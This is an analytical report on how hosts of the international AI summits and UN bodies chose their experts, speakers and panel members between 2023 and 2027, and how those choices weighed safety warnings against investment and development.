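Hinton had won the Nobel Prize in physics four months earlier, but the institute never mentioned him in its publicity for the scientific days. He was due to speak in Paris that week at a different conference, along with two other Nobel winners, the journalist Maria Ressa and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded the year before, organised that conference.

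There is no public evidence on whether Jordan's committee invited Hinton, so we can't conclude that the French kept him out. He may have preferred an event on the subject he cared about. But the separate conference brought many of the best-known people on the worried side within a short journey of the official programme, so the organisers could easily have given them more room on it.

The summit itself gave little room to discussion of AI risk. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, judged that such discussions were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations had to hold their sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The discussion of the Safety Report took place in "a back room", and Wildeford also complained that the summit had pushed the report into one of many side events. Bengio thought the summit had missed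 its opportunity, according to Axios, and Anthropic used similar words. Tech Policy Press quoted Russell's objection that "you cannot have innovation without safety".

These critics all had a stake in the earlier agenda, and some would have been unhappy with any summit that wasn't mainly about catastrophic risk. But that doesn't explain RUSI's other complaint, that the summit also gave little attention to current harms. If RUSI is right, the time taken from extinction risk went mostly to investment and adoption rather than to the subjects Britain's critics had asked for in 2023. The brochure did include whole themes on work, the public interest and the environment, but this didn't guarantee them time on the main stage.

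Bouverot defended the balance. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she told AFP, as The News International reported, adding that there was a "very real opportunity aspect as well". The brochure promised that the summit would avoid no subject and called safety and security "central to trust". Poupard's group on trust had brought in more than 20 governments, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. Some outsiders also thought the change was overdue. An article in Tech Policy Press described the extinction scenarios as far-fetched and welcomed a summit that largely ignored them.

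The defence is more convincing for the preparations than for the summit itself. France had put an envoy in charge of the subject and consulted widely on it. But the complaint is about who spoke to the leaders and the press, and neither Bouverot's remark nor the brochure really addresses that.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, stated the new framing more plainly than his hosts had, telling the summit that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety". France had not chosen him for his views, since a host that wants the United States at a summit takes whomever Washington sends. He also went further than the French, who still had a safety theme and wanted a joint declaration. EPC's *The Paris Summit* reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Vance's line would have been out of place at Bletchley, but in Paris several company leaders were saying milder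 versions of it from the same stage.

Bengio's plenary is the main evidence against the charge that the French excluded the warnings. He presented the Safety Report in a talk at an official event of the summit week and also took part in a roundtable there. Bouverot opened the event, and three ministers attended. Nuria Oliver, who runs the ELLIS research unit in Alicante, took part in both the talk and the roundtable. Few of the other 93 speakers probably had a larger role.

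The scientists deserve most of the credit for this. A committee of academics put Bengio in a plenary on the Safety Report, held on a university campus the week before. Four days later, the same report was presented in a back room of the building where the leaders met and where Bouverot's team had more control. The institute also did little to advertise his plenary. Its advance list of confirmed speakers omitted him, though the list was only a selection, and its long recap quotes Jordan, LeCun, Schölkopf, Aghion and several others without mentioning Bengio or the report.

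## New Delhi, February 2026, and preparations for Geneva in 2027

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one a year later, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Britain had capped Bletchley at about 100 people, while India expected 250,000 visitors (DW, 2026), most of them presumably for the exhibition. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026), the programme had more than 3,000 speakers and over 500 sessions. A programme that long probably includes someone with almost any opinion about AI, so the leadership of the official groups and the few prominent speaking places are better evidence of whom the government chose to put forward.

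Indian officials described the summits' change of focus since Bletchley as progress. According to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025), Jitin Prasada, a junior minister for electronics and IT, said the summits had moved from risk at Bletchley to ethics and inclusion in Seoul, and then to putting agreed principles into practice in Paris. His description of Paris was generous, since investment got most of the attention there.

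### Seven working groups and one chair

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised the summit through the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. The summit had seven working groups, called "chakras", on skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic growth. More than 100 countries took part, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

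Mohammad Safirulla, a director at the mission, said the groups brought together "experts from 112 countries and international organisations" (IIT Madras, 2025). He was using "experts" loosely. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, co-chaired the group on safe and trusted AI with an ambassador from Brazil. In the interview *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he said that its members all represented countries or international organisations, and that no companies took part. Governments therefore filled most of the seats, and the group was probably closer to a negotiation than to a panel of scientists.

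That left the chair as the main place where India could choose an expert. V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, publicly thanked the ministry for "making my colleague" a co-chair and for choosing the institute. He did not mention an application or a competition. (The Press Information Bureau (2025) calls Ravindran the chair, and Brazil and Japan supplied the co-chairs.)

The ministry chose someone the government already knew. Ravindran had led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, which came out shortly before the summit. He told Singh that his role in both the committee and the summit "could not help but inform the discussion", and that the working group's first draft borrowed principles from the Indian guidelines. He and his co-chairs agreed from the first day that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI, which he said had also been India's position. Twenty-two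 countries endorsed the final guidance note.

If a government wants an international text to start from its own policy, one of the best choices for chair is the person who led the drafting of that policy. The ministry may simply have wanted a chair who knew the subject, but the effect would have been much the same.

Other experts could contribute at a two-day event that Ravindran's Centre for Responsible AI hosted in Chennai in December 2025. The working group met privately on the second day. The speakers included Sriraam Natarajan of the University of Texas at Dallas and, by video, Peter Mattson of MLCommons, which maintains tests for AI systems. Leading AI companies fund MLCommons, so industry had some input into the discussions even though it was not represented in the group.

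### Ravindran's other appointments

Ravindran had accumulated several official roles by the time the summit ended:

- **India's AI governance guidelines:** he led the drafting committee.
- **The Reserve Bank of India's FREE-AI framework,** on AI in finance: Singh lists it among the projects he had been involved in.
- **The Safety Report:** India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel came from IIT Madras, and Singh's list also includes the "UK State of the Science report", the Safety Report's original name. He was almost certainly the nominee.
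- **The summit:** he chaired the working group, and his centre was one of the summit's "knowledge partners", institutions that supply expertise, according to DT Next's *India-AI Impact Summit*.
- **The UN scientific panel:** the General Assembly appointed him on 12 February 2026, four days before the summit opened.

India could not have given him the UN seat by itself. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* reports that the panel's members came from a pool of more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. His appointment suggests that people outside the Indian government also rate him highly. It may also suggest that having many government appointments helps a candidate in an open call. The two explanations are hard to separate.

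The earlier appointments resemble Britain's early nominations to the IPCC, many of which went to scientists the officials already knew. When officials need an AI expert quickly, they will think first of the person who did the previous job well.

Ravindran's views also suit a host that wants to talk about development. He told Singh that it would have been wrong to open a summit in the Global South with existential risk, because AI could do so much there for health care, education and public services. He imagined a speaker announcing a "0.0001 percent" risk. He was probably exaggerating for effect, but the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent, 50,000 times as high. Asked for the most overused term in AI safety, he called it a tie between "existential risk" and "explainability".

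Ravindran also recommended the Safety Report to listeners, but he preferred the previous edition and said he disagreed with many things in the current one, without specifying which. Bengio had narrowed the current edition to emerging risks, so Ravindran's preference fits his other remarks.

He gave this interview in June 2026, after the ministry had chosen him, so it doesn't show what the ministry knew at the time. The ministry did have the guidelines, which he says are as much about enabling AI as regulating it. But he also counts job losses as a safety issue and wants more attention paid to people's emotional dependence on AI.

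### The research symposium

India set aside 18 February for scientists. The government co-hosted the event with the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, according to the Embassy of India in Manila's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, and announced it through the IndiaAI Mission, according to the institute's *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact (RSAI 2026)*. Researchers could submit their own work, and NDTV's *100 CEOs, 250 Submissions* reports more than 250 submissions from India and abroad. This resembled France's partnership with Polytechnique, except that the ministry kept its own name on the event and held it at the summit's main venue.

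The four keynote speakers, as reported in DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026), were:

| Speaker | Affiliation | Position on extinction risk before the meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Signed the warning |
| Wendy Hall | University of Southampton | No clear position |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Signed the warning |
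| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs, New York University | Rejected the warning |

LeCun is again hard to classify. He had left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, which DQIndia lists before his university post. If he is counted under his company, the keynotes split evenly between companies and universities. Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) called him a professor in its list of expected guests, which would make it three academics and one company head. DT Next also mentions Ravindran in connection with the symposium's keynotes, but DQIndia reports only these four.

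The tally is two warnings, one rejection and one speaker with no clear position. Korea's forum had no warnings, and Li, the keynote speaker at the Paris summit, had taken no clear position. Hassabis is a doubtful example of a warning because a government hoping for Google's investment would have wanted him whatever he had signed. Without him, the tally is one of each.

India's treatment of Bengio shows that hosts with a development or competitiveness agenda did not simply keep warnings out. Earlier that month he had published the 2026 Safety Report, which the United States declined to back, and India had no reason to expect him to celebrate deployment. It still gave him a keynote at Bharat Mandapam, the convention centre where the leaders would meet the next day, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, spoke at the same event. In Paris, the organisers had moved the discussion of his report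 to a back room.

It also gave LeCun the last keynote, so the audience heard the two Turing Award winners disagree. P. J. Narayanan, a former director of IIIT Hyderabad, told the audience that the organisers wanted the event to "spur dialogue and discussion". Inviting both men was an obvious way to do that, and a safe one, since it made the organisers hard to accuse of taking a side. The organisers might also have chosen the two men only because they were famous. The Indian press routinely introduced both as "godfathers of AI", as ETV Bharat's *India AI Summit 2026* did.

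None of the four worked mainly in India. Local experts such as Ravindran and Narayanan helped organise the work, while foreigners gave the talks that would attract attention. France had done something similar at Polytechnique.

### The leaders' day

The official plan for the following day centred on politicians and company leaders. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026) lists an opening ceremony with speeches by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the French president, the UN Secretary-General and "various top industry leaders", followed by a plenary for heads of state, ministers and international organisations. In the late afternoon, Modi was to join a round table of chief executives on investment, research collaboration, supply chains and deployment. The plan mentions no session for scientists. It covers only Modi's own day, and scientists may well have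 spoken in other rooms, but it shows which guests the government wanted next to him.

He was also to meet 35 to 40 corporate leaders one on one, and officials linked the week's discussions to nearly $100 billion of possible investment, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, had announced confirmed guests the month before. The seven named in Outlook Business' *Who's Joining India AI Impact Summit in Delhi Next Month?* were Bill Gates and the heads of six companies, including Adobe, Salesforce and FedEx.

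Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic, the other two company heads who had signed the extinction warning with Hassabis, were also on the lists of expected guests. India was therefore willing to have people who had warned of extinction around its leaders, provided they ran large AI companies. ETV Bharat further blurred the distinction between executives and scientists by listing Amodei, Hassabis and Mensch of Mistral as "renowned AI researchers". All three have research backgrounds, but they were there as chief executives representing their companies.

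Hosts rarely reveal whom they dropped, but India once did so by accident, in a case that apparently had nothing to do with the speaker's opinions about AI. Gates was due to give a keynote on 19 February. His name had recently appeared in the Epstein files, documents connected with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and an Indian politician posted screenshots showing that the organisers had removed him from the website's list of key attendees. His foundation then said he would speak after all, but the plan changed again a few hours before the speech, according to AI Magazine's *What's the Aim of the AI Impact Summit and Who's Attending?*.

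### Indian models, platforms and companies

The government's guide to the working groups, *Seven Chakras*, is also an advertisement for India. For each group it states the international aim in a sentence or two and then lists Indian programmes. Most of them belong to the state:

- BHASHINI, a language platform covering more than 36 languages in text and 22 in speech, which the guide presents as a way to include people in digital services
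- Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot that answers more than 20,000 questions a day from farmers about a benefit scheme
- AIKosh, a public library of over 7,400 datasets and 273 AI models
- a portal offering researchers and startups more than 38,000 graphics processors, at less than half the usual international price
- a secure cluster of 3,000 more processors, under construction, for "sovereign and strategic applications".

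The guide calls AI a "strategic national tool" for India and connects nearly every item to either public services or self-reliance. Even the section on safety ends by saying the group "reinforces national priorities of inclusion, growth and digital sovereignty". Korea had promoted Samsung and Naver, and France had promoted Mistral, but the Indian guide names no private Indian AI company. The only companies it names are Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which together plan to invest more than 5 trillion rupees in India, and it lists them in a section about "indigenous AI innovation".

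Indian companies did get attention elsewhere. A photograph in India Tribune's *'India-AI Impact Summit' to focus on 7 Chakras* (2026) shows the round table Modi held with AI startups at his residence on 8 January. Salil Parekh, head of the IT services company Infosys, was on a prominent panel about AI agents, according to Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026). In another government backgrounder, the Press Information Bureau mentioned the promotion of Indian-made models and said it expected the summit to help make India a "global hub" for AI.

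The emphasis on public platforms may have come partly from India's lack of a company to match the leading American and Chinese ones. Ravindran acknowledged this gap in June, saying he did not know whether Indian models could find security flaws as the best foreign ones did. He thought India should try to join the two leading countries rather than only bargain with them for access. India therefore had more to show in farming and translation than in frontier AI, and it had a practical reason to seat the foreign chief executives near the front.

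### Did the mix change only because the summits grew?

PMIndia's official estimate for New Delhi was about 100 chief executives and founders, 150 academics and researchers, and 400 technology chiefs, vice-presidents and philanthropists, which would make academics 23 percent of the 650. Excluding governments and international organisations, universities and research institutes made up 30 percent of the entries at Bletchley and 19 percent at Seoul. The comparison is loose because the Indian figures count people and the earlier lists count organisations. The Indian categories also leave out campaign groups and unions, unless the philanthropists include a few.

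The summits' growth would make people who warn of extinction less visible even if nobody excluded them. At Bletchley, about 15 percent of the academic and civil society bodies worked mainly on extreme risks or funded such work. To keep that share among 3,000 speakers, India would have needed some 450 people from a community that was small in 2023.

Larger guest lists don't explain the companies' growing share so well. There are plenty of academics and campaigners to invite, so a host could expand every group at the same rate. The Seoul summit was much smaller than Bletchley, and the companies' share still rose, although refusals may have contributed to the rise.

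The summit's size also does not explain who spoke beside the leaders, because an opening ceremony has room for only a handful of speakers whether 100 or 250,000 people attend. The Indian government's plan for those places named industry as a group and did not mention scientists. Chief executives had an obvious role in Modi's round table on investment, while a computer scientist with a new report on risk had none. The purpose of the session probably mattered more than any general preference for companies.

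Ravindran disputes that safety lost out, estimating that more than 60 percent of the events were about safety and related matters. But he counted topics as broad as access to AI and cross-border collaboration, so the figure cannot be compared with Bletchley's narrow agenda. He is right that India had not abandoned safety, since one of seven working groups dealt with it and Bengio gave a keynote, but both were separate from the round table with the chief executives.

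### Geneva, 21 and 22 June 2027

The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told the leaders in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the next summit and work with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, according to Swissinfo (2026). In August 2026 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, chose the summit's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities. These are to use AI to drive prosperity and progress for all and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", in the words of *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, had said in July that Switzerland also wanted to include developing countries and to connect rules, science and practical uses more closely, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

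The Federal Council appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate. She was director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will help set the summit's direction, including its scientific positioning, and persuade important people to take part. Under her overall direction, Rösti's department leads the preparations with the foreign and economic ministries, according to Hediger's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

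The Swiss government said it chose Gianotti for her experience of running a complex international scientific institution, her network, and her ties to Swiss science after more than twenty years in Geneva, none of which concerns AI. Clifford's contacts probably influenced who was invited to Bletchley, while Gianotti's are likely to be among physicists, heads of research institutions and science ministers. Choosing a particle physicist also lets Switzerland avoid taking sides between the camps in AI, at least until it selects speakers.

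The August announcement did not name any scientific advisers or describe how Switzerland would select them. It did include a rule that sponsors' money must not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. The rule is welcome, but it does not explicitly cover invitations or speaking places, which a sponsor might want most. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) put the summit's expected cost at nearly 6 million francs.

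Switzerland started consulting people early. On 1 April 2026, at the government's invitation, the foundation ICT4Peace held a workshop in Zurich for about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society. Two Swiss ambassadors moderated it, and researcher Katharina Frey of ETH Zurich and Daniel Dobos of the telecoms company Swisscom led smaller groups, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Attendance was by invitation only, but the organisers also collected written submissions through an open call and included them in their report to the government, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026).

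The association digitalswitzerland is coordinating a national AI action plan, which it intends as the central Swiss contribution to the Geneva summit. It hopes the summit will present the country as "a premier location for trustworthy AI". The government has also approved a series of preliminary events called "Road to Geneva". C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists one of them for 10 November, a conference on how Switzerland could depend less on American and Chinese AI. A centre at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised it.

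## The UN advisory body and the Security Council's briefers, 2023 to 2025

On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the 39 members of his High-level Advisory Body on AI. They had a year to recommend how the world should govern AI, and their proposals included the scientific panel that the UN later set up. Guterres had advertised places on the body, whereas Britain filled its summit by invitation.

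### Twenty-three days to apply

The call for nominations opened on 9 August 2023, according to a UN email that Moreira passed on to a mailing list (*UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*, 2023). It closed on 31 August. Anyone could nominate an expert, and experts could nominate themselves.

The UN's call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, set broad criteria. It asked for "leading, relevant expertise" in governing AI or in a field that uses it. The UN welcomed serving and former officials as well as people from industry, civil society and academia, and it wanted the group balanced by region, gender, age and discipline. It would judge each nominee on "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute", but it did not explain what made someone suitable.

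In *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, Global Partners Digital and 27 other civil society organisations (2023) complained about this to Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. They wanted the criteria published and six more weeks to nominate candidates. Networks of campaign groups usually agree on joint candidates through a committee, which takes longer than three weeks. The organisations argued that this process helps people who would otherwise rarely reach such posts. They also noted that the UN's original 2020 plan had promised civil society a place, whereas the call said only that the body "may" include it.

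The UN kept its deadline. It received over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, so roughly one nominee in fifty was selected. The campaigners had asked the UN to publish the names of the other nominees, but it does not seem to have done so.

A senior UN official told reporters the day before the announcement that Gill's office had selected the members, with input from UNESCO and other UN organisations (Henshall (2023), *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*). Gill was one of the 39, so the office gave a seat to its own head, though it is normal for the official who runs a process like this to sit on the resulting group.

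The UN had originally planned for "up to 32 experts", according to its *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. It didn't explain why it added seven more. The UN had many kinds of balance to achieve, and adding a seat was probably easier than refusing one to a region or a large company.

### Who got the seats

The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) gives each member's post and country. Sorted by the post that comes first, the members look like this:

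| Kind of post | Seats | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University or research institute | 16 | Wendy Hall (Southampton), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| National government, parliament or court | 9 | Ministers or officials from Spain, Kenya, Singapore |
| Company | 6 | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony |
| Civil society group or foundation | 4 | Mozilla Foundation, Digital Rights Foundation Pakistan |
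| United Nations | 1 | Amandeep Gill |
| Other | 3 | An Israeli health-care provider, a legal consultant, a digital anthropologist |

Seven of the nine state employees worked for governments or government agencies in Brazil, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Of the other two, one sat on the Shura Council, Saudi Arabia's appointed parliament, and one was chief of staff to a judge on Mexico's Supreme Court. All 39 members served "in their personal capacity". A professor can do that easily enough, but it's hard to see how the Emirati minister for AI could advise on regulating AI purely as a private person.

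Companies had about 15 percent of the seats, less than half their share of the Bletchley list. Five of the six company members came from technology firms, and the sixth, Ian Bremmer, runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group. Asked about conflicts of interest, the UN official told reporters that impartiality would "come about organically" from bringing various interests together. This might work when two companies' interests conflict, but it would work less well when all the companies want the same thing, such as lighter regulation, especially as the group had only four members from campaign groups and foundations and none from a trade union.

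Hiroaki Kitano of Sony was one of the six. A few months later, Japan nominated him to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, and China nominated Zeng. Britain had asked governments to avoid big commercial interests on that panel, but the UN had openly invited industry to apply for its advisory body.

Guterres described the group as "gender-balanced, geographically diverse", and said it spanned generations, in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. He was right about gender, with 20 women and 19 men. The members came from 33 countries:

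- Asia, including the Middle East: 12
- Europe, including Russia: 12
- Africa: 6
- Latin America and the Caribbean: 4
- North America: 3
- Oceania: 1
- no country given: 1 (Gill).

The UN described only three members as coming from the United States, but nine worked for American organisations. It listed Mira Murati of OpenAI under Albania, James Manyika of Google under Zimbabwe, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft under New Zealand and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face under India. (Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, although France later claimed it as a national champion.) Two of the six African members worked for American organisations. These affiliations were public, and a Zimbabwean at Google may well see things that a Californian would miss. Still, a rule that balances nationalities does little to spread seats among employers, and AI experts are more concentrated by employer than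 by nationality.

The list includes people with very different worries about AI. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Zeng had signed the extinction statement. Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake signed the joint statement on present harms at Bletchley a week later. None of the three 2018 Turing Award winners was a member. Without the nominees' names, there is no way to tell whether Gill's office turned down any of the three or they never applied.

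### How the Security Council invites a briefer

The Security Council's president for the month proposes briefers without a call for applications, under rule 39 of the Council's procedure. *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer* quotes the rule, which doesn't define competence or require the president to consider more than one candidate.

If another member objects to a briefer the president has proposed and the president insists, the Council votes, and the proposal needs nine votes to pass. The decision is procedural, so permanent members cannot veto it. Such votes are rare. Russia lost one in October 2020, when it held the presidency and wanted a particular briefer at a meeting on chemical weapons in Syria.

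Members usually object to a speaker's role in a conflict rather than to the speaker's expertise. In April 2023 Russia invited its children's commissioner to an informal meeting of Council members. The International Criminal Court wanted the commissioner over the deportation of Ukrainian children, and Britain and the United States responded to the invitation by blocking the UN's live broadcast. PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) quotes Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, as saying "There's a limit" about Russia's choice of speaker.

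Nobody objected to the outside experts at the Council's three formal meetings on AI between 2023 and 2025. A president who wants to avoid a vote on a speaker has a reason to choose a famous scientist over, for example, a campaigner against one member's use of facial recognition. Otherwise the president is about as free as a summit host choosing a keynote speaker, except that a meeting has time for only a couple of experts.

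### Six briefers under three presidencies

The six outside experts appear in the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) and *9821st meeting* (2024), and in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), which is an automatic transcript. Guterres also briefed the Council each time.

| Presidency | Briefer | Nationality or origin | Main employer | Position on extinction risk before the meeting |
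| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom, July 2023 | Jack Clark | British | Anthropic | No clear personal position |
| United Kingdom, July 2023 | Yi Zeng | Chinese | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Signed the warning |
| United States, December 2024 | Yann LeCun | French | Meta | Rejected the warning |
| United States, December 2024 | Fei-Fei Li | Chinese-born American | Stanford University | No clear position |
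| South Korea, September 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Canadian | Université de Montréal | Signed the warning |
| South Korea, September 2025 | Yejin Choi | Grew up in South Korea | Stanford University | No clear position |

The tally is two warnings, one rejection and three people with no clear position. Clark's entry is the least certain. Dario Amodei, who founded Anthropic with him and others, had signed the extinction statement, but that does not establish Clark's own position.

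### Britain changes its speakers

Britain's original choices were different. On 2 July 2023, Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, published a forecast, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that listed the expected briefers as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Twelve days later the British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, named Clark and Zeng instead in a letter to the Secretary-General, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023). She attached a concept note, the short paper in which a presidency explains what a meeting is for, but did not mention the change.

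Each pair had one person from a leading Western AI developer and one prominent in Chinese AI. Britain seems to have decided what kinds of speaker it wanted before looking for people, which would also explain how it could replace both speakers so quickly.

Hassabis would have been the clearest case in this history of a government promoting its national champion, since Britain would have put the head of its best-known AI company in front of the Security Council four months before its own summit. He may have been left off the final list only because he had another engagement that day, even though Britain preferred him, or officials may have held back because they thought DeepMind would look too much like an advertisement. Clark is British, but he helped to found an American company.

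The UK government introduced Zeng as co-director of the China-UK Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, and also mentioned his laboratory post. British officials had therefore already put him forward internationally once before he chaired a session at Bletchley.

The pair suited Britain's priorities, since one had signed the extinction statement and the other was a founder of a company whose head had signed it. Woodward's concept note covered the benefits of AI at length, from monitoring ceasefires to discovering drugs. But it also mentioned that "many leading experts" had warned that more general AI could endanger humanity, and it listed "AI frontier risks" such as biological threats and cyberattacks. Security Council Report thought the meeting was part of the same British campaign as the coming summit. The note also suggested that Council members could give civil society experts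 a platform, but Britain gave neither of its two places to such an expert.

### LeCun at a Biden administration meeting

The American choice of LeCun is harder to explain, because the government was promoting work on AI safety and he had publicly rejected the extinction warning. Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, chaired the meeting on 19 December 2024. He told the Council that the United States had launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the month before, to develop shared tests for AI systems. The Commerce Department had its own institute and a nominee on the Safety Report's panel. LeCun told the Council there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk".

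The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a safety institute can test for cyberattacks or biological misuse without taking a position on extinction risk. LeCun also said that large models "must go through rigorous testing". But the administration could easily have chosen a famous scientist more enthusiastic about its safety work.

The American concept note offers a better explanation. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises its questions, which included how to narrow the digital divide and how to reduce the risks of AI while avoiding "a patchwork of global governance" that might hold back innovation and keep developing countries from the benefits. LeCun's advocacy of open models is relevant to both questions, and Li's briefing, which called for public investment and wider access, also fitted. American diplomats at the UN had also been presenting AI largely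 as a matter of development that year. They introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was about using it for sustainable development, and set up a group on the same subject with Morocco.

The State Department, which presumably made the choice, may therefore have been thinking about how to win over other governments at the UN, while the Commerce Department worked on safety. This is a guess, but it makes more sense than the Biden administration having adopted LeCun's view of extinction risk. A government this large can have several AI policies at once, and its choice of expert may reflect only the organising department's priorities.

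Whatever the reason, the choice benefited Meta. LeCun told the Council that people had downloaded the company's Llama models 650 million times, and he asked governments not to let regulation hinder open models. Both briefers worked for American institutions. This was the only time that all of a presidency's outside experts worked for employers in its own country. Li thanked Blinken for inviting her, both in the meeting record and in her published text (Li (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*). But the State Department had chosen experts from Meta and Stanford, as any other presidency might have done, and South Korea did choose one from Stanford the following year.

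### Bengio by video, Choi in person

South Korea made AI the main event of its Security Council presidency in September 2025. President Lee Jae Myung, Yoon's successor, chaired the debate on AI during the week when world leaders gather in New York. The Korean press stressed that he was the first Korean president to preside over a Council open debate, as in asiae.co.kr's *First Korean President to Preside Over Security Council Open Debate*.

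The Korean ambassador, Cha (2025), asked in the concept note, *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, how to get the most benefit from AI at the least risk. Cha named mostly risks of misuse, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and new weapons of mass destruction. The note referred to "unintended consequences" but not to the loss of human control or to danger to humanity as a whole, which the British had at least mentioned.

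South Korea nevertheless invited Bengio, who was, after Hinton, the best-known scientist warning about those dangers. The year before, the foreign ministry had given its keynotes in Seoul to Ng, who rejected such warnings, and to Raibert. The government had changed since then, and its priorities may have too. Bengio was also easy for Korea to think of, because the ministers in Seoul had drawn on his Safety Report. He appeared by video, so he didn't have to be free to travel.

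Choi came closest to being a national choice. She told the Council that it was "deeply meaningful" for someone who grew up in South Korea to speak under the country's presidency. But she worked for Stanford, and her invitation gave no seat to a Korean company or university. France had similarly invited expatriate researchers to its scientific conference.

Together, Bengio and Choi closely matched the themes of Lee's speech. Lee warned that AI might grow into a predator, like the tiger cub in Hinton's comparison, and that a technological divide might worsen inequality. Bengio talked about dangers, and Choi about smaller models that more countries could afford to build. Lee spoke after the invitations had gone out, but a president's office prepares such a speech well in advance, so it probably reflects what the government wanted from the meeting.

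### How far three meetings can test the match

Britain's choice fits its stated priorities well, and South Korea's fits reasonably well. The American choice fits only if the priority was access and innovation rather than safety. With only three meetings, though, one different invitation could change the result. If Bengio had spoken that December instead of LeCun, the United States would appear to have championed safety consistently.

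A pair of speakers is easier to match to a meeting's concept note than a single speaker. A Council president with two places to fill will often look for contrast, such as one speaker from industry and one from a university, or one worried and one hopeful. The concept notes for these meetings mention both opportunities and risks, so almost any pair would match something in them. Gender may also have mattered. The American and Korean pairs each had a man and a woman, and by 2025 Britain, the United States and South Korea had all joined a commitment to strong representation of women from civil society among the Council's briefers, according to *Women civil society at the UN Security Council (September–December 2025)*. The commitment doesn't cover academics like Li and Choi, but it suggests that diplomats had gender in mind.

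The briefers' employers show a clearer pattern than their opinions. Four of the six briefers worked for American organisations, and two of them, Li and Choi, belonged to the same institute at Stanford. None worked in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, although African members of the Council had been "particularly vocal" about the digital divide, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In October 2023 Gill's office had filled ten of the advisory body's 39 places with people from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and any president of the Council could have invited one of them.

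## Appointing the UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 to 2026

The Secretary-General's advisory body finished its work in 2024 by proposing a standing scientific panel on AI. Member states agreed to create one that September in the Global Digital Compact, but they did not settle who would choose the scientists until August 2025.

### Six months of drafts

The UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led the negotiations. They began with a discussion document, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), and changed the selection rule in every draft that followed:

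| Date in 2025 | Text | Who would choose the members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February | Elements paper | A selection committee would oversee open nominations. |
| 19 March | Zero draft | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers. |
| 15 May | First revision | A committee of 20 would appoint 40 members. Governments would elect half the committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the rest. |
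| 4 June | Second revision | The Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 for the Assembly to appoint. |
| June | Third revision | The same, with no more than two members per nationality. |
| 17 July | Fourth revision | The same, but without the nationality limit or any mention of governments' nominations. |
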